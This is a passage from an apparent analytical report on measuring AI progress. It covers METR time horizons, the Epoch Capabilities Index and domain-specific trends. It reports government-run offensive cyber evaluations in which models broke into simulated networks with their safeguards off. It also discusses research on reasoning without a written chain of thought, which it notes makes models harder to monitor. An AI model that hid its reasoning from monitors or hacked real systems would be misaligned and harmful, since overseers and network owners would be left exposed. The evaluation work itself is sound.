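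ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger engineers had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, METR's times for hard tasks would be too short compared with its times for easy ones, and true growth would be faster than measured. The opposite error is also possible. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), the first author of the 2025 paper, reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong.

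Such an error matters more over short periods. If the times for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be and those for short tasks were right, correcting the error would remove one doubling out of about 14 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly matters. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it could remove one doubling out of 2.4, raising the doubling time over those nine months from 113 days to 193. That could eliminate most of the evidence for a faster recent pace, although Barry's tests suggest that a twofold error is a severe case.

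### Where task length says little about difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. To check this, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on those left out. Their curve predicted these results better than METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, mostly because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

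A model that improves only slightly can cross the stretch, and its horizon then grows fifteenfold. That is almost four doublings, which would normally take about 17 months. During part of the period from 2023 to early 2025, frontier models' true horizons, in minutes, would therefore have grown much faster than their abilities improved.

METR's published figures largely avoid this jump by accident. METR's method fits a straight line, which can't follow the flat stretch, so it spreads the gain evenly over the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost match the logarithms of METR's horizons and account for 99.6% of their variation.

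METR's line for 2023 to 2025 therefore shows fairly well how fast models' ability on these tasks rose, even though its task lengths in minutes are unreliable. One reason for distrusting growth rates that start in 2024 is that the step from 5 minutes to an hour would be easy if those were true horizons. That reason is weaker because METR's figures for the period behave more like ability scores. The correction also makes almost no difference to the strongest models, whose horizons lie beyond the flat stretch.

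Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the estimates. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole curve. Barry changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its performance strictly better, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

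*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, gives a similar example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours. The author objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from only 14 tasks. A commenter replied that many other curves fit the success rates and still give exponential growth. Both are right, because the choice of curve can change one model's horizon by half, but it would have to affect early and late models very differently to remove a trend covering several orders of magnitude.

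### The case against the graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, is the most sweeping published criticism and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". Apart from the tasks being artificial, Witkin's main complaint is about the people METR timed. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour and offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the largest bonus, so most people would have made more money by working slowly.

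Witkin also cites METR's evidence that its human completion times are too long, including the finding that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that, on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Kwa concedes much of this in his account of the method's limits, which METR published the same month. He writes that top engineers would be faster, that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter, and that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He defends the long-run growth rate, arguing that the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result and that tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000 can show that rate even if the individual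 times are poor.

Witkin anticipates this defence and argues that the errors are not uniform. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, while the shortest tasks leave little room for improvement. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower and growth slower, as in the last row of the first table. This is the strongest part of the criticism, but its effect on the growth rate is limited. In the extreme case where contractors' times are exactly right for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest, growth from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 would fall from about 14 doublings to 10, and the average doubling time over those seven years would rise from roughly 6 months to 8. The time spent reading instructions has the opposite effect, because it inflates the measured length of short tasks proportionally more than that of long ones.

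Witkin also objects that the confidence intervals ignore error in the human completion times and would be enormous if they included it. ErnestScribbler confirms the omission but finds that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. That calculation can't rule out a bias shared by everyone METR recruited.

Witkin also found public solutions for about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify, and he suspects that models had seen many of the answers in training. METR counts about 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 as public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, with the exception of Claude Opus 4.6, so memorised answers probably explain little of the overall trend.

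Defenders of the graph point to similar growth on other benchmarks. Witkin replies, in a comment on Transformer, that those benchmarks have the same faults, including guessed human times, and that the laboratories tune their models for all of them. Kwa acknowledges a version of the tuning problem, since any task a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning. Better human timings wouldn't fix that. The growth could be real on these tasks and still overstate progress on other work, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google.

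*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism. Because people also fail at long tasks, it proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The faster figure is a fragile basis for a forecast because it depends on where two curves cross: the AI's success rate and the contractors', both of which fall as tasks get longer. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement moves the crossing point a long way. Kwa adds that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

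### What the trend is still good for

The longer the period between two models, the less an error in either one's measured time horizon affects the estimated doubling time. The table assumes a true doubling time of 4.3 months and shows the estimated doubling time if the later model's horizon is measured at half or twice its true value. A factor of two is METR's usual margin of error for models that don't saturate its tests.

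| Time between models | Later horizon measured at half its true value | Later horizon measured at twice its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | apparent decline | 1.8 months |
| 1 year | 6.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 3 years | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |

METR's results therefore can't show whether progress was faster in one quarter than in the previous one, or which of two models is ahead when the gap is only 20%. Errors partly cancel when METR tests both models on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in caring about differences of that size. An investor who revises their estimate of the growth rate after each new result is mostly reacting to noise.

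The evidence is much stronger over several years. None of the known errors is large enough to account for the growth in AI's ability to complete well-defined software tasks, or to raise its average doubling time since 2019 much above eight months. The trend can also be used to estimate roughly when AI will reach a given capability. At the recent pace, a twofold error in the time horizon shifts that date by about four months, which is tolerable when planning a data centre that takes years to build.

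Extrapolating the trend adds a further source of error that none of these corrections addresses. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian likewise see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than those now available. Even if growth stays exponential, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time implies that horizons will be 5 to 11 times as long after one year and 23 to 113 times as long after two.

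## What a composite index of many benchmarks shows from month to month

METR's chart depends on one collection of tasks, which is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general capability, combines dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can still distinguish between models after any one benchmark saturates. It also has a dated score for nearly every major release, which makes it well suited to tracking changes from month to month.

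### Joining easy and hard tests

Epoch AI's method is the one that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They compare it to chess ratings. Each model has one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, D. A benchmark also has a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise as models get better. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

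A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The same model can do well on one test and badly on a harder one. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, for example, has an ability of 142 in one of Epoch AI's data sets. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Small cases can be solved by hand, because under the formula the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals α(C − D). On any one test, equal steps in ability therefore add equal amounts to the log odds. Suppose four models take two tests.

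| Model | Easy test | Log odds | Hard test | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50.0% | 0 | – | – |
| Q | 88.1% | 2 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| R | 98.2% | 4 | 37.8% | −0.5 |
| S | – | – | 62.2% | 0.5 |

P and S have no test in common, but Q and R have scores on both tests. From Q to R, the log odds rise by 2 on the easy test and by 1 on the hard one, so the easy test is twice as steep. P is 2 below Q on the easy test and S is 1 above R on the hard test. Both gaps match the gap between Q and R, so the four models are equally spaced.

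The scores can't determine the size of that space or where the scale begins. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If P is set at 130 and R at 150 in the example, Q comes out at 140 and S at 160. The easy test then has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 155.

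Scores close to 100% are nearly useless for estimating ability. If R had scored one percentage point higher on the easy test, its estimated ability based on that test alone would have been four points higher, compared with only 0.4 points for the same change on the hard test. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so the calculation has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement affects the index.

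### Sixteen records in 26 months

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises by about 14 points a year, and its line for earlier, non-reasoning models rises by about 6. The lower figure averages two very different periods. The highest score by a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. How much of the faster pace began with reasoning models therefore depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the scores.

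The table lists the records of the reasoning era. The first thirteen scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 | 104 |
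| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 | 56 |
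| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 164 | – | about 1.5 | 84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 166, later 169 | – | about 2 | under 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 174 | – | 5 | 40–69 |

The last three scores come from later versions of the index. The date for Claude Fable 5.1 is the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the month for OpenAI's model comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the November record in *The Epoch Brief*.

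The gain from each new record varies even more than the time between records. Of the 26 points gained between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, almost a quarter came from o1, while o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 together added 6%. No model set a new record for twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5, and then three models raised the record by roughly ten points in ten weeks.

Yet the first thirteen records lie close to the line, at an average distance of 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. GPT-5 Pro is the furthest away, just over two points below. A simple least-squares fit gives a slope of 14 points a year, give or take about one. Progress on this scale has therefore been regular over nearly two years, although few individual steps were close to the average.

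### What the index can show about one month

The average gain of 1.2 points a month is small compared with the uncertainty in individual scores. The 90% intervals for the four record-setting models of February to June 2026 are 5.1 to 6.4 points wide, or about three points either way. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.2 points either way (3 × √2). The table shows the effect of this uncertainty when true progress is exactly 14 points a year.

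| Time between two models | True gain | 90% range of measured gain | The same range as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | −3.1 to 5.4 | −37 to 65 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | −0.7 to 7.7 | −3 to 31 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 2.8 to 11.2 | 6 to 22 |
| 12 months | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.2 | 10 to 18 |

ECI scores for two models released a month apart could show anything from a steep decline to more than four times the true pace of progress. Even over three months, a doubling of the pace would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Two ECI scores are therefore almost no evidence that AI progress sped up or slowed down last month.

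The table is somewhat too pessimistic, because the errors are partly shared. Models released close together take many of the same benchmarks, so if Epoch AI overestimates the difficulty of one, it overestimates the ability of every model that took it, and the gap between the models changes much less. For example, in June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both had risen by more than a point, to 162.5 and 161.7, but they were still about a point apart.

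Epoch AI's direct comparisons support the same conclusion. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the two scores had independent errors of three points each, a 99% probability would require a gap of about six points, but the earlier version of the index put the models only two points apart. The newer version may have widened the gap, but shared errors probably account for some of this confidence. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, is only 72%.

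If half of the error variance is shared, the uncertainty on a gap falls from 4.2 points to 3. If four fifths is shared, it falls to 1.9, which is still more than an average month's progress. The larger gap of five points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would exceed the uncertainty even if none of the error were shared, assuming their scores are about as uncertain as those of earlier record-setters. That is good evidence of a better model, but a single release provides little evidence about how quickly better models will arrive.

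Using many models at once also helps. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Their simulation had a single clean break in the trend, but they note that a real acceleration might be more gradual, so detecting one could take longer.

### Why one model has several scores

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Jaeho Lee described its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by 11 November. Between those dates, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method gives better-justified ranges and the direct comparisons between models. It moved the scores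 of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it may not explain all of Astra's three-point rise.

The two fixed scores add to the drift at the top of the scale, and this effect grows as the frontier moves further above 150. A model at 170 is 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice the distance between the two anchors. If new data make the underlying gap between the anchors 5% smaller but leave the model's underlying distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged, Epoch AI still sets the anchors 20 points apart, so the model's score rises from 170 to about 172 even though the model hasn't changed.

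A gain is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same version of the index. Subtracting Claude Fable 5's September score from Claude Fable 5.2's November score gives a gain of 11.5 points in five months, or about 27 a year. If the revision raised Claude Fable 5.2's score as much as it raised Astra's, the true gain was closer to 8.5 points, or 20 a year.

The same problem affects judgements about whether November's record broke the trend. Epoch AI's September data gave a central forecast of 168.0 for a record-setter released on 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 is at the very top of that range, but a three-point revision would put it at 171 on the September scale, comfortably inside. Bogaart and colleagues describe the score as above trend and also caution that it is a single data point. (Anthropic's in-house version of the index is a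 different scale again, with mostly private benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes.)

### Whether a point is always the same size

All these calculations treat a point as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says this is true in theory, and that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units in this sense. Degrees Celsius are equal units, because each is the same increase in temperature, but points on a mathematics test are not. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

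If Lewis is right, the index can rank models but can't show whether progress is steady, because the formula sets the spacing. For example, suppose the four imaginary models' expected scores rise in a straight line with ability until they reach 100%, instead of along an S-curve. This formula also fits all six results perfectly, with P still at 130 and R at 150.

| Model | S-curve | Straight line |
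|---|---|---|
| P | 130 | 130 |
| Q | 140 | 146 |
| R | 150 | 150 |
| S | 160 | 155 |

The order is the same, but steady progress has turned into a large jump followed by much smaller steps. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two tests and some extreme scores. Lewis reports that on Epoch AI's actual data, an S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line explained 86.8%, so the two fit almost equally well. Lewis accepts that the choice between them mostly affects fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases.

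His larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. People design new tests to separate current models. If progress slowed while new tests became better at detecting small differences, the index could still rise in a straight line. The formula can separate the two effects only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the index can only rank the models.

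Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis found that the slopes of these newer benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year may therefore come from a change in what the index measures. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks could be steeper and progress could also be faster.

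Lewis's argument also explains why the same progress can appear as a straight line in Epoch AI's index and an exponential in METR's time horizons. METR's formula for success has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of ability, so a steady gain in points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate for models since 2023.

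Neither description is obviously the true one. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, would be a greater advance over Claude Opus 4.5, at 293, than Claude Opus 4.5 was over having no AI, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that the time horizon may grow exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. But he allows that time could be the right unit, in which case steady gains in test scores would mask exponential progress.

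The best defence of the index is that it can predict other results even if its units are unequal. In the example, model P never took the hard test, but the S-curve formula predicts a score of about 8%. Relabelling the scale would not change that prediction, because the model and the test's curve would move together. Such predictions are possible for real models because Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI score into an expected result. The straight-line formula predicts 0% for P, so an actual result could help decide between the two formulas. Lewis notes that chess ratings switched to a different curve because weaker players won more often than the old one predicted. Results at the extremes of AI benchmarks are still too noisy for a similar test.

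The index's agreement with METR also supports the index, since METR uses different tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence about acceleration, because METR also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply, so both measures could be distorted in the same way.

For forecasting, "linear" only has to mean that a straight line on this scale has passed close to the records so far. An investor can use that line to estimate the next record score, and from that the likely results on other benchmarks, without deciding whether a point in 2026 represents as much progress as one in 2024. Claims that progress has doubled, or that one release was twice as big an advance as another, deserve much less trust because they assume that every point represents the same amount of progress.

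Predicting benchmark results is also easier than predicting useful work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, because the price people will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them.

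Quality-adjusted prices have the same problem. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a benchmark-based ability scale to estimate that the price of AI of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Removing benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the spacing between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year.

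## How the pace differs across reasoning, cyber security and other domains

METR's chart covers mostly software tasks, and Epoch AI's index combines many subjects into one number, so neither shows whether AI improves equally fast in every domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the firm Lyptus Research have measured time horizons for hacking tasks. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, measured them for questions that models answer without writing out their reasoning. For comparison, the table starts with the doubling times that METR (2026) estimated for software.

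| Domain | Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% horizon | 2019–2025 | 6.4 months |
| Software | 50% horizon | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| Mathematics contests, science questions, programming | 50% horizon | to mid-2025 | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer | 50% horizon | to March 2025 | similar to software |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | time between failures | to mid-2025 | about 20 months |
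| Cyber security (AISI) | 80% horizon | November 2025 estimate | 8 months |
| Cyber security (AISI) | 80% horizon | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Cyber security (Lyptus) | time horizon | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Cyber security (Lyptus) | time horizon | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Answers without written reasoning | 50% horizon | 2019 to April 2026 | about a year |

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

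METR based its comparison almost entirely on published scores rather than new experiments, and estimated how long people would need for each benchmark's questions. If a benchmark had separate results for easy and hard questions, METR fitted its usual curve. If there was only an overall score, METR assumed the curve had the average steepness from its own software tasks and found the horizon that would produce that score.

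Contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions and competitive programming had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and METR's own tasks were in the middle of the group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. METR estimated that these skills were about two years behind, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap, since 5.6 doublings at four months each take about 23 months. Apart from self-driving, the domains differed much more in horizon length than in growth rate. Where AI is still weak, it may therefore just be running late, though METR studied too few such fields to tell whether they would catch up or stagnate.

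Computer use, at least, has kept improving. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. These scores are success rates rather than time horizons, so they don't give a doubling time.

The human times used in the 2025 comparison are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, METR estimated how a contestant should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions. For another, one of its researchers timed himself. The method also works only where longer tasks are harder for AI, which is not true in every domain. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of ability, and METR left video out of its main results.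 On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on higher-paying jobs as on lower-paying ones.

Updating the comparison is difficult for a similar reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, found that only a few benchmarks report human completion times directly. Researchers can't calculate a time horizon for the others without guessing those times.

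### Hacking tasks

Cyber security has the best separate measurements. In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

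AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Plans based on the November estimate would have needed revising by spring. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates for METR's 80% software horizons since late 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing, also gives a doubling time of eight months in some areas.

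Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. With the limit, AISI probably underestimates recent growth, because newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens.

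Epoch AI found a similar break by a different method. It built one index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly test writing code that exploits a software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Lyptus Research's figures, which come from tests with ten security professionals, depend on the starting date, as METR's software figures do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours when limited to two million tokens. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. That would put hacking two doublings behind software, although Lyptus's token limit may explain part of the gap.

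AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges, including one that no model had solved before. Capability can therefore jump without the release of a new model.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team defended the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

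One range can't show a growth rate, even when success on it goes from 0% to 100%. On METR's software tasks, the horizon has to double about seven times, on average, before success at a given task length rises from 10% to 90%. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take nearly three years. But that average covers many tasks. A single task can go from failure to success after a small improvement, and the Zero Energy result shows only that the improvement between July and September was enough for this task.

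### Mathematics, software and science

Epoch AI also calculates its index separately for mathematics and software. The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

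We can't tell from these scores whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI again sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each domain. Even if AI had improved twice as fast at mathematics as at programming between those two models, both scores would have risen by 20 points. The separate scores are useful for finding a model's relative strengths and one-off jumps.

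| Model | General | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

Lee gave these scores in September 2026, when Astra's 170 was a record for mathematics. At the general index's pace of 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress. Fable 5.1 was behind Astra overall but ahead of it on software by about two and a half months. This continues an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that nearly every generation of Anthropic's models had been relatively strong at software. A business that buys AI for one purpose may therefore see a different leading model, and larger or smaller improvements, than the general index shows.

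Research-level mathematics has moved fastest in 2026, and its main test has little room left to measure further progress. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's published comparison as compiled by the software company Vellum. Opus 5 was released in late July and the other two in September, so the error rate fell from 27% to 2% in under two months. However, the models come from two companies, and Opus 5's low score may partly reflect Claude's weaker mathematics.

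With Tier 4 saturated, unsolved problems are the natural next test. Vellum reports that Astra produced two proofs about gaps between prime numbers. An internal version had generated ten formal results in August, for roughly $2,000 in tokens. These are real advances in mathematics, but they are hard to turn into a growth rate because open problems have no common scale of difficulty, and the number solved depends on how many people try and how much computing they use.

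The same release brought much smaller gains in biology and medicine. According to Vellum, Astra scored 37.8% on GeneBench Pro, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.5%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when Astra didn't know a fact, it guessed wrongly 51% of the time, down from 92%, while the share of facts it got right rose only modestly. Percentages on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but these differences are large enough to make it unsafe to assume that medicine will progress at the pace of mathematics.

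The software around a model can also affect its score more than a generation of model improvements does. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% with one that preserves its earlier reasoning. Someone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would mistake the 37 points gained from the set-up for progress in the models themselves.

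### "Think Fast" and a trend that broke upwards

*Think Fast* measured what models can do without a chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before answering. The models had to answer immediately, usually with a single token. For each model, the researchers estimated how long people take on questions that the model gets right half the time. Safety researchers care about the result because they monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that can plan without writing anything down is harder to monitor.

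In the study, which covered models from 2019 to April 2026, the horizon doubled about once a year and reached 3.0 minutes with GPT-5.5. The researchers' median projection was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the same tests on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. AISI had estimated 30 minutes using mathematics questions alone. The rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, which would have taken roughly two to four years at the old pace but took under five months.

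The size of the jump is very uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard questions to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The researchers tried several ways to work around this problem on the 31 short-answer benchmarks.

| Treatment | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results as they stand | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
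| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Add three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, all failed | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5 hours |
| Remove the benchmarks Astra saturates | 9 minutes | not given |

(The 43 minutes is the median of repeated resampling, while the others are direct fits.)

A commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks because the fitted curve doesn't predict that Astra would fail them. The researchers replied that they can learn little from the curve when so many tests are saturated, and that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles. The objection is fair, but it strengthens the finding, because assuming that Astra fails these benchmarks can only lower the estimates, and every estimate in the table is still above the 7 minutes projected for 2028.

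GPT-5.5's confidence interval is a better reason for doubt, because it runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes and includes the whole range proposed for Astra. According to the post, Astra's median horizon on the 16 benchmarks where it has a usable horizon of its own is only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. But those 16 exclude the tests on which Astra answered nearly everything correctly, which include many of its largest gains.

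Comparing the two models' scores on the same benchmarks avoids most of these problems.

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
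| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

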